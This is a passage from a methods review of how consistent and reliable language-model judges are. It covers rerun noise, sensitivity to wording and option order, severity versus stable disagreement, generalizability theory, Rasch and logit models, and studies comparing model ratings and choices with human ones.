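| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but nearly all of those changes were noise that also appeared on reruns. Without the rerun baseline, it would have looked very sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdicts on a rerun, but rewording changed some of them. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on a rerun. The highest figure for a single kind of rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentence structure changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close, at 9.1%, when the exceptions moved to the front.

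Weng and colleagues found that switching to the lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. That is at least three times the effect of any equivalent rewording, so their figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. More worryingly, 18–43% of all the changes they counted were on clear cases with equivalent policies, where the verdict should have been settled. The ranking of the judges also depended on the policy. Among the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes under the first policy and the most under a second one.

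In *Not ready for the bench*, a study of legal interpretation, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found much less consistency in older models. They asked 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, and phrased the question nine ways. Some versions reversed the options, while others asked whether the customer was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed with a statement. The models gave the same verdict on all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

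The models could have changed their verdicts because of a question's wording, without reconsidering the contract. Six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes in the plainest version of the question. A model that nearly always says "yes" will contradict itself when the question contains a "not". Four of the nine versions produced about two thirds of the minority verdicts, and three of those four used disagreement or negation. Without those four, about a third of the combinations were unanimous. For about half the disputes (68), GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine versions. So the study is good evidence that these models handled some question forms badly, but weaker evidence that they had no stable reading of the contracts.

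Yagubyan also found large effects. A second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. But the new prompt added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording changed, and chance could have reversed some close majorities.

People's answers change with wording too, so the models' consistency should be measured against a human baseline. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models and 150 people questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, along with reworded versions. Most of the models were about as consistent as the people. The people answered both versions in one session and may have remembered some answers, which would have made them look more consistent than they were.

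Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire when the answer scale was reversed to run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Earlier research suggests that reversing the scale hardly affects people. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether order and wording generally affect models more than they affect people.

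### Surrounding text

Irrelevant details elsewhere in the prompt can also change a verdict. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about review committees to the safety policy, 2.5–10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these would have changed on a rerun anyway, but random changes alone would be unlikely to go mostly in one direction.

Spelling mistakes in the text being judged can have a similar effect. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models decide whether each of 3,822 texts was neutral or supported one side of a question that invited a stereotype. They then added typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation. At a realistic error rate, these together changed 12.3% of verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B (2024), but only 2.1% for GPT-5.4 and 1.8% for Gemma-4-12B (both 2026). Changes from neutral to biased outnumbered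 the reverse by up to 120 to 1. The researchers designed the errors to preserve meaning but didn't check each text, so a few of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

### A new version of the model

Providers update their models, sometimes without announcing it. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they warn that the same judges may behave differently later. If a model is updated between a test and a retest, the two sets of results come from different raters, even if the model's name stays the same.

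Yagubyan's results give some idea of how much an upgrade could change. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini come from successive generations of one company's models, and their majority verdicts over 50 runs agreed on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Taking the majority removes most of the noise, so the disagreement mainly reflects stable differences between the models. A single verdict from either model matched that model's own majority 86% of the time, but two single verdicts from the same model would agree only about 80% of the time, because both contain noise. With only 29 questions, the true rate of agreement between the two models' majorities could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%.

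A model's sensitivity to the form of a question can also change between versions. In Huang's tests with reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased against the word "yes", while its successor, Sonnet 5, was biased towards it. A correction that works for one version may therefore make the next one worse.

To find out whether an update has changed a model's policy, a developer can have the model judge a fixed set of cases several times before and after the update, then compare the change in its judgments with the usual variation between reruns.

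### Consistent disagreement with people

A model can score answers consistently and still agree very poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open models from 2024 each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of the nine human annotators' scores at only 0.275 and 0.340. The annotators agreed so closely that the agreement ceiling was almost 1, so noise in the models' or the annotators' scores explains hardly any of the gap.

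LLaMA-3-8B, the more repeatable model, was also more lenient. It scored the answers 23 points higher than the people did on average, while Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. Leniency alone can't lower a correlation, so the models must also have ranked the answers differently. The different rankings don't necessarily reflect different values. LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics, perhaps because it often couldn't distinguish correct mathematics from incorrect.

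### Which variations count as noise?

A preference for the first option is difficult to classify because it looks like noise only when the order of the options changes between runs. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of answers at temperature zero. On 80 pairs, it chooses the same answer in either order. On the other 20, which are close, it always chooses whichever answer comes first. If the order never changes, all 100 verdicts will be the same on every run. If the developer shuffles the answers within each pair before each run, two runs will disagree on about 10 pairs, even though the model follows the same rule both times.

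Position is a cue in this example, and the model gives it a stable weight. A regression that included position would find that weight, while one that left it out would treat the effect as unexplained variation. Neither result is wrong, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding what to count:

- If the reference standard treats a difference as relevant, a change in the verdict is part of the model's judgment policy. Replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one is an example.
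- If the standard treats the difference as irrelevant, and it will vary in use without any connection to what the model is judging, the change counts as noise. The order of two answers is an example if the developer shuffles it.
- If the difference is irrelevant but stays fixed in use, or tends to accompany certain cases, its effect is a systematic error, however repeatable the verdicts are.

The classification therefore depends on the reference standard and on how the developer will use the model. If the developer always puts the old chatbot's answer first and the new one's second, the old chatbot will win all 20 close pairs. If the developer shuffles the order, each chatbot will win about 10, so the order adds noise but favours neither. Likewise, the wording of the instructions has a systematic effect if a company uses one prompt for everything, but adds noise if each team writes its own.

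Typos belong in the third group if some writers make more of them than others. A judge that tends to call misspelled text biased will repeatedly make the same mistake about those writers, and averaging more runs won't correct it. The effect is also harder for a developer to cancel than the effect of order, because a typo has no opposite to balance it.

The same rule determines which reliability to use in the agreement ceiling. On identical reruns, Qwen 3 8B has a reliability of 0.992. If the order of the two answers is shuffled independently on each run, it will differ between two runs half the time, so about 10% of the verdicts will disagree. If the verdicts split evenly between the two answers, that lowers the reliability to about 0.81. A developer who ran the model on each pair in only one order should use the higher figure when comparing it with people, but any effect of that order will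 then look like a difference in policy. It is better to average the model's verdicts over both orders and several equivalent wordings before comparing its weights with another rater's.

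## How are severity, stable patterns and noise separated across many raters?

Comparing raters' weights two at a time is unwieldy with many raters. Twenty people and five models make 300 pairs, each with its own policy similarity (G). With that many raters, researchers usually analyze all the scores together and split the variation into differences between cases, differences in severity, stable disagreements over particular cases, and noise.

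### The parts of a score

Suppose every rater scores every case on several occasions. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall mean + case + severity + pattern + noise

- The *case effect* is how far the case's average over all raters lies from the overall mean.
- *Severity* is the rater effect, or how far the rater's average over all cases lies from the overall mean.
- The *stable pattern* is the rater-by-case effect. It is how far this rater's usual score for this case lies from what the case effect and the rater's severity would predict.
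- *Noise* is the occasion effect, or how far this particular score lies from the rater's usual score for the case.

If the raters and cases are random samples, the effects are uncorrelated and their variances, called *variance components*, add up to the total variance of the scores.

Different weights contribute to the stable pattern. In the steady pair, whose weights for detail and intent are reversed, the person's score is 0.3 × (detail − intent) above the average of the two, and the model's is the same distance below it. If detail and intent have the same mean, neither rater is more severe, and all their disagreement is stable pattern. But a misreading or a reaction to an unrecorded cue also counts as stable pattern if it recurs every time.

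Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* calls severity differences *level noise*, stable patterns *stable pattern noise*, and variation between occasions *occasion noise*. Kahneman told Science Friday that some judges are harsher on young defendants than on old ones, while others are the reverse. He also said that pattern noise is the main source of noise in quite a few situations.

Some occasion effects shift all of a rater's scores together. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature. If a study collected all of one judge's decisions on a single hot day, the effect of the heat would look like severity. Similarly, if a language model gives all its scores under a single wording of the instructions, the effect of that wording can look like severity.

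### A worked example

Suppose a panel and a model score three cases. The model scores each case many times, so its averages are exact. The panel's averages serve as the reference.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model average | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Severity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The model scores one point higher than the panel on average, which is its severity relative to the panel. The pattern is the difference that remains after subtracting that point: the model is still one point above the panel on case 1 and is one point below it on case 2.

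A single run of the model lands half a point above or below its average for the case, equally often. The mean squared difference between single runs and the human averages is then

1.92 = 1.00 (severity) + 0.67 (pattern) + 0.25 (noise)

Severity contributes 1² = 1.00, the pattern contributes (1² + 1² + 0²) / 3 = 0.67, and noise contributes 0.5² = 0.25. These add without cross terms because the pattern averages zero over the cases and the noise averages zero within each case.

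Subtracting one point from every model score would reduce the total to 0.92. Averaging ten runs would cut the noise to 0.025 but leave a total of 1.69. Neither step would change the 0.67, because it comes from how the model ranks case 1 relative to case 2. With a real panel, some of the apparent pattern would be noise in the human averages, and the researcher would have to estimate that noise and subtract it.

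### Why one judgment per case is not enough

If each rater judges each case only once, pattern and noise cannot be separated, because only their sum is observed. In the example, a developer with one run per case would get an apparent pattern of anywhere from 0.22 to 1.56, depending on the direction of the noise.

A second run separates stable patterns from noise, because the same rater's two runs on a case differ only through noise. Half the average squared difference between the runs estimates the noise variance. Averaging the two runs still leaves half of that variance, so the researcher subtracts that half from the variance of the apparent pattern.

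*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* shows how repeat ratings can separate a person's stable pattern from noise. Ratings of how dominant a face looks correlated at 0.62 with the same person's later ratings but at only 0.37 with other people's. Apart from severity, which doesn't affect correlations, the variance is therefore roughly 37% shared between people, 25% stable personal pattern and 38% noise. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so personal patterns account for only about 8%.

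Repeated judgments from a language model can be misleading if the model didn't generate each one separately. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 model judgments of chatbot answers, running each judge three times on each answer. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and sent it again. The estimated noise was zero until Anand found the fault.

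We may learn little even from real repeats if the model is nearly deterministic. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge's scores didn't change at all between runs, so its reliability was 1.000, as it would have been for a very bad judge that never varied. The paper instead used three phrasings of the instructions as the repeats. In simulations of a judge that was perfectly consistent within each phrasing, this gave an average reliability of 0.865. But the middle 90% of results ran from 0.667 to 0.988, so three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate.

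### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for educational tests and published the standard account in 1972. Researchers use it to estimate how much a score would change with other raters, tasks or occasions. A *generalizability study* estimates the variance components, and a *decision study* uses them to predict how reliable scores would be with a given number of raters and tasks.

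In a writing exam, the students are what the exam measures. If every student does the same tasks and every rater marks all the work, the reliability of a student's average mark is

coefficient = student / [student + (student × task) / n_t + (student × rater) / n_r + (student × task × rater) / (n_t × n_r)]

Each term is a variance component, n_t is the number of tasks and n_r is the number of raters. The × between names marks an interaction, such as a student doing unusually well on one task. Severity doesn't appear, because a strict rater lowers every student's mark equally, which doesn't change the ranking. A second coefficient, Φ, includes severity, which matters if there is a fixed pass mark.

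Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this to a Chinese exam. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails, which two trained people and seven AI models marked. The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 and are all now old. These are the components for the stories:

| Component | Human raters | AI raters |
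|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Severity | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Student × task × rater, with noise | 0.068 | 0.311 |

For two human raters and two stories, the coefficient is 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.047 + 0.030 + 0.017), or about 0.75. For two AI raters it is 0.65. Song and colleagues also combined the stories and emails. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

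The AI raters differed less in severity than the people did, but they disagreed more about which students had written better. Most of this extra disagreement is in the last row, which combines noise with raters' stable reactions to particular essays because no rater marked the same essay twice. The 0.71 coefficient is for two different models, not two runs of one model, so it shows that the models disagreed with each other more than the two trained examiners did. It doesn't measure how well the AI raters agreed with the human raters. With 30 students and only two human raters, these estimates are all rough.

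The same data show why agreement on a single task can be misleading. On one email task, two people's marks correlated at about 0.85. But one person's mark on one task had a reliability of only 0.54 as a measure of how well a student writes such emails in general. For the AI raters, the correlation was 0.65 and the reliability was 0.29. A student's performance varied a great deal from one email to another, and having a second rater mark the same email can't reveal that variation.

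A stable pattern is especially troublesome when it attaches to the thing being measured. Anand's study was meant to compare chatbots. If a judge consistently prefers one chatbot's style, asking more questions will only reproduce the preference. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient can't exceed

chatbot / (chatbot + chatbot × judge)

This ceiling was 0.80 on MT-Bench with six current models as judges, and 0.60 when Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate. The ceiling rose to 0.99 when the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, although that estimate rests on only 11 chatbots. Much of the disagreement between judges evidently came from how they used the scale.

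The choice of judge can be the largest source of uncertainty in a safety test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model judges decide whether each of 141 chatbot responses was safe. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeat-run noise was a large component in single ratings, but it accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average score because that average covered so many runs.

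Variance components measure how much raters differ, so a mistake that all of them make is counted as part of the case effect. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) reports on 16 models that rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with expert observers. When the ratings were compared with how much the teachers' students learned, the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. The models largely shared their errors, so a panel of them could look highly reliable and still be wrong. Learning gains are a noisy measure of a single lesson, but the comparison with the experts also suggests that the models share errors.

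### Rasch models of raters

The methods so far treat a score as a number, so a step from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. *Rasch models*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, instead predict the probability of each answer. The version for several raters gives the odds that a rater chooses answer k over the answer just below it:

log(p_k / p_k₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

In a study of hate speech, θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hard it is to agree with a given statement about it. δ is low for "this comment is insulting" and high for "this comment calls for mass killing". α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the added difficulty of giving answer k. Noise has no separate term because the model predicts probabilities, which already allow for some random variation. The model captures stable patterns only if the researcher adds a term for them.

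Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with people in this way. They started from an existing collection in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about social media comments. They fixed θ and δ at the values implied by the human answers, then estimated each model's severity on 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which here means they were quicker to call a comment hateful.

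The models also differed widely in severity. Llama 3.3 70B's was −1.27 and GPT-5.4's was −0.18. The gap of 1.09 means that Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

A single severity figure doesn't capture all of the disagreement. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for every combination of the nine models and ten questions, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about nine at the loosest threshold they marked. The models were more likely than their general severity predicted to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, 88% of the people and 88% of the models agreed that one comment about disabled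 people was violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the more extreme questions more literally.

Each model answered only once per comment. That was enough to estimate the 90 terms, because each estimate uses 70 comments and much of the noise averages out. But without repeated answers, we can't tell whether a model's odd answer to a particular comment would recur.

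How much raters differ in severity can also depend on how clear the criteria are. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) fitted a Rasch model to the scores that three people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning system gave to teachers' written comments on classroom videos. When the task was to analyse the students' thinking, the variance in severity was 0.25, compared with 11.05 between the teachers. When the task was to evaluate how the teacher in the video had responded, which leaves more to interpretation, the variance in severity was 6.34, almost as large as the 7.08 between teachers. Five raters are too few to estimate the variance in severity precisely, but the increase is very large. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks.

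### Bridge: linking the deviation to cues

A stable pattern shows that a model departs from people on certain cases, but not which features of those cases matter. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, proposed a method called Bridge that estimates this. It assumes that every answer has a hidden human score, and that the model's hidden score is

Z_model = β × Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

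The X values are cues such as length, and each γ is the extra weight the model gives that cue compared with people. β is how strongly the model's hidden score follows the human one. People and the model use separate sets of cutoffs to turn their hidden scores into ratings, so the cutoffs can account for a difference in severity.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

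1. They obtain the probability that the model gives each possible rating, either from its token probabilities or by sampling 50 answers.
2. They find the hidden scores and cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. For a yes/no rating, the hidden score is simply log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes".
3. They run a regression that predicts the human ratings from the model's hidden scores and the cues, which gives β and every γ.

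Suppose a model has a 60% chance of calling an answer good, so its hidden score is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The answer is one standard deviation longer than average, and the γ for length is −0.8. If β is 1 and the cutoffs are both zero, the human score is 0.41 − (−0.8) = 1.21, so a person has a 77% chance of calling the answer good.

Maia Polo and colleagues tried Bridge on six AI judges from 2024 and 2025 and two collections of human ratings. In both collections, all six judges gave less credit for length than people did. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the judges also gave less credit for creative and engaging answers and more for bold text. The differences were no longer significant on technical questions alone, though that sample could have been too small to detect them.

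The finding on length seems to contradict earlier research by Dubois and colleagues, which found that model judges favour long answers. Both could be true, since a judge can favour long answers but do so less than people do. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to a difference in method, because they compared individual answers while Dubois and colleagues compared whole systems. The sizes of the γ values are also hard to compare between judges, because each is in the units of that judge's own hidden score.

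Bridge's equation has no term for stable disagreement that the cues don't explain, so it makes the demanding assumption that the cues explain all of it. Suppose longer answers tend to be more accurate, and people notice the accuracy but the judge often misses it. If accuracy isn't among the cues, Bridge may report that the judge undervalues length when the judge is actually failing to check facts. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that omitted cues can distort the results, and that their estimates describe associations, since they didn't experimentally change the length of any answer. The method also assumes one human score per answer, so when a panel is divided, it compares the judge with a compromise score that may not reflect any rater's view.

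### Is a stable difference noise?

Kahneman and colleagues call one variance component stable pattern noise. Researchers who study how people judge faces and art call the same component "private taste" and don't treat it as an error.

Kahneman and colleagues count stable differences between judges as noise because they take the point of view of an institution whose judges are supposed to be interchangeable. A defendant who gets a longer sentence because of which judge heard the case has been harmed by chance, even if both judges are sincere and consistent.

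Doherty and colleagues object that these are often honest differences of opinion, because they think a judge's policy reflects "the goals, values, training, and experience of the judge". Calling the differences noise encourages people to average them out without asking who is right.

Doherty and colleagues equate a judge's policy with stable pattern noise, but the two aren't quite the same. A judge's policy covers everything the judge does consistently, including what all the other judges do too. Stable pattern noise is only the part that departs from the average judge. If every judge followed the same policy perfectly, there would be no stable pattern noise.

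Severity is just as hard to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that someone who gives high ratings for attractiveness may find people more attractive or may just use the top of the scale more. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of artworks, describes two versions of an index of private taste, one that counts only the stable pattern and one that adds severity. The researchers had no strong preference between them. Similarly, if a model rates every reply two points more harmful than people do, the ratings alone don't show whether it treats the replies as more harmful or only uses higher numbers.

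A case from the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which one of Doherty's co-authors helped with, gives both sides some support. The agency found that trucking companies were getting different fines for identical violations, the kind of unwanted lottery that Kahneman and colleagues object to. In 2005 its investigators each set fines for the same set of cases. Facilitators then showed them how much they disagreed and how differently they weighted criteria such as culpability and past conduct. The investigators argued about the weights over several rounds of discussion and settled on a common policy, which the agency built into the software they use.

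## Can choices show whether a preference is weak or the chooser is noisy?

In many tests, raters choose between two options instead of rating each one. For example, they pick the better of two answers or decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Severity can't distort a choice, because a strict rater marks both options down equally. But choices contain less information than ratings. If someone picks A over B 88% of the time, the person may have a strong preference and a lot of noise, or a weak preference and little noise.

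### The logit model

Researchers usually analyse choices with the *logit model*. It gives each option a *utility*, V, which is the sum of the option's cues multiplied by their weights. It then adds random noise to each utility and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale s, the probability of choosing A is

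P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B) / s))

The *log-odds* of A, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), are (V_A − V_B) / s. A utility difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1 gives an 88% chance of choosing A, and so does a difference of 1 with a scale of 0.5. Collecting more choices won't distinguish these cases, because the probabilities for every pair of options depend only on the ratio of the utility difference to the noise scale.

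The weights fitted to a person's choices also depend on how noisy that person is. Suppose two people pick the more harmful of two replies, and both weight detail at 0.8 and intent at 0.2. If the first person's noise scale is 1 and the second's is 0.5, the fitted coefficients will be 0.8 and 0.2 for the first but 1.6 and 0.4 for the second. The first person seems to care half as much about both but is only noisier. A regression on ratings would give both people about the same raw weights, because the rating scale supplies a unit that choices lack.

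For this reason, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned researchers in 1993 against comparing raw logit coefficients from different groups. They proposed first checking whether one group's coefficients are all the same multiple of the other's. If they are, a difference in noise is enough to explain the results. But a group that cared twice as much about everything would produce the same pattern.

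Researchers can remove the ambiguity by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising AI models, requires the weights to add up to 1, which leaves only one possible noise scale. However, this convention cannot represent someone who cares less about everything, because that person would get the same weights as everyone else and a larger noise scale.

### When the noise is really disagreement

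A group of 100 people can also choose A 88% of the time without any noise, if 88 of them always choose A and the other 12 always choose B.

| | Choices of A | Same answer when the same person chooses twice |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 2, noise scale 1 | 88% | 79% |
| Difference of 1, noise scale 0.5 | 88% | 79% |
| 88 people always choose A, 12 always choose B | 88% | 100% |

Asking each person the same question again distinguishes the third group from the other two. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, for example, repeated answers showed that most of the split over the most evenly divided pair of patients came from people who disagreed with each other. A logit model fitted to everyone's answers together would have represented that split as near-indifference.

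Repetition doesn't distinguish the first two rows, however. Both kinds of chooser give the same answer twice 79% of the time.

### Temperature as a known noise scale

Researchers can control the noise in a language model's choices in a way they can't with people. When a model answers with a single token, "A" or "B", the log-odds of "A" are its score minus the score of "B", all divided by the temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is exactly the logit model, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the noise scale.

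The experimenter therefore sets the noise by choosing the temperature. With a score gap of 2 in A's favor, the model chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, 88% at 1 and 98% at 0.5. Multiplying the log-odds by the temperature recovers the gap of 2 each time. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that changing the temperature never changes which answer is most likely. Similarly, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of 15 countries, based on comparisons between them, hardly changed at temperatures from 0 to 1.

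Knowing the temperature still doesn't reveal how much the model cares. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, all at a temperature of 1. They modelled the score of each portfolio as

score = κ × (μ − β × R)

where μ is the expected return in percentage points, R is a measure of risk (the squared standard deviation plus the squared expected return), β is risk aversion, and κ converts a percentage point of return into score units. Across the models, β varied by a factor of nearly 4 and κ by a factor of nearly 40.

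For example, suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 5% and 10%. According to the fitted values, Gemma 4 31B would choose the first portfolio more than 99.9% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B would choose it only 53% of the time. Llama is only somewhat more risk-averse. If it kept its own β but had Gemma's κ, it would choose the first portfolio 99% of the time.

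The low κ could mean that Llama's preference about money is weak, or that its scores are close together whatever the question. Testing it on questions with obvious answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the scores were just as close there, the second would be more likely.

The same problem can distort comparisons of how consistent models are. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and measured how much this changed the odds between the first two. On their index, where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 scored 0.12. But the index is based on log-odds, which are always small for Llama. Converting the average change into percentage points of return gives roughly 4 points for Llama and 2 for Gemma, so Llama may be the less consistent model despite its much higher score. This conversion is rough because it starts from averages.

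### Why this fails when the model reasons first

If a model reasons before answering, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the final answer. The probability of choosing A becomes an average over all the lines of reasoning r that the model might produce:

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

Suppose 88% of these lines of reasoning end by recommending A, the rest recommend B, and the final token always follows the recommendation. The lines that recommend A are then like the 88 people who always choose A. Lowering the temperature for the final token alone would leave A's share at 88%. Lowering it throughout would also change which lines of reasoning the model produces, and there is no simple formula for the effect.

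Developers can still measure how often a reasoning model chooses A by running it many times, but they no longer know the noise scale. Some providers also don't let users set the temperature freely. Experiments therefore often vary the temperature only for immediate answers. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) did this with a guessing game and found that higher temperatures moved the choices towards an even split.

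### Ratios of weights

Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the noise scale. If the divisor is the coefficient on price, the result is a *willingness to pay*, the price increase that would exactly offset a feature.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues had three models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and six other features, including access to the hotel's club. The coefficients in the table are for standardised cues.

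| | Club access coefficient | Price coefficient | Willingness to pay for club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

Gemini's coefficient for club access is five times Llama's, but its implied willingness to pay for access is less than half of Llama's. In an earlier study of hotel guests, willingness to pay was HK$437, lower than for any of the three models.

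Ratios show what a model would trade for what, but not how strong its preferences are overall. They also become unstable when price has little effect. After Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user's company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for the club rose to HK$92,562, probably because its price coefficient was close to zero. When the user was a budget-conscious student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. The logit model couldn't be fitted to those choices, because a larger price coefficient would always fit them better.

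Cancelling the noise scale doesn't remove the effects of wording either. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved Llama's willingness to pay for it.

In this study, the researchers set the temperature to zero and counted as "noise" whatever the formula failed to explain across the 240 pairs, not randomness between runs. Llama's smaller coefficients may therefore reflect a stable rule that the formula doesn't capture, just as a low R can in a regression on ratings. Ten further runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave broadly similar values, but Llama's varied the most from run to run.

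### Mixed logit, easy cases and "undecided"

A *mixed logit* model lets the weights vary from person to person. With several choices from each person, it can separate disagreement within a group from individual randomness. But it usually has the same noise scale for everyone, so a noisier person will appear to have smaller weights. Reusens and colleagues didn't use it because they treated each AI model, with a given prompt and settings, as a single chooser.

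Another approach is to include easy cases, where one option is better in every respect. Choosing the worse one is then probably a *lapse*, such as a misreading or a slip. If a chooser answers at random on a share λ of cases and otherwise follows the logit model, the probability of choosing A is

λ/2 + (1 − λ) × P(A)

Someone who picks the worse option in 2% of easy cases has a lapse rate (λ) of about 4%. If that person chooses A 88% of the time in a hard case, the rate without lapses would be about 90%. This correction assumes that lapses are equally common in easy and hard cases. It also leaves the main problem unsolved, because the noise that reverses close decisions rarely changes easy ones.

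Buchanan and Foster's easy cases can't be used to estimate lapses. All 12 models passed them, but a model needed only to give the better portfolio a higher probability than the worse one, so 51% was enough.

Offering an "undecided" answer provides more information. Suppose people choose it whenever the utility difference, including noise, is smaller than some threshold.

| | A | Undecided | B |
|---|---|---|---|
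| Difference 2, noise scale 1, threshold 1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Difference 1, noise scale 0.5, threshold 1 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Difference 1, noise scale 0.5, threshold 0.5 | 73% | 22% | 5% |

If everyone has the same threshold, the person with the weaker preference is undecided more often, as the first two rows show. But a person with a weak preference and a low threshold gives the same answers as someone with a strong preference and a high one. The method therefore works only if people and models mean the same thing by "undecided", and we can't tell from their choices whether they do.

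### Asking how strong the preference is

Researchers can also ask raters directly how strong a preference is, in dollars. The average of repeated answers then measures strength, and their spread measures noise. This works only if a given dollar amount represents the same strength of preference from one question to the next.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026). Each model read a description of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. One type of question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

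The two types of answer should be consistent. If a model predicts that the user would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost $180, it should also predict that the user would become indifferent between them if the second room's price rose by $60.

The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times per model, then found the item values that best fitted all the average answers. This split each answer into three parts:

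answer = value implied by the best fit + persistent discrepancy + noise

More runs would average out the noise but not the persistent discrepancies, which were too large for chance to explain in every model. After the best fit, the typical remaining error was 2–6% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. The researchers caution that the hotel questions had a different structure, so the domains aren't directly comparable.

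The two types of question gave significantly different answers in 42–88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. They pointed to opposite choices in as few as one of the 48 (GPT-5.5) and as many as six (Claude Opus 4.8), with each result clear enough that noise was unlikely to explain it.

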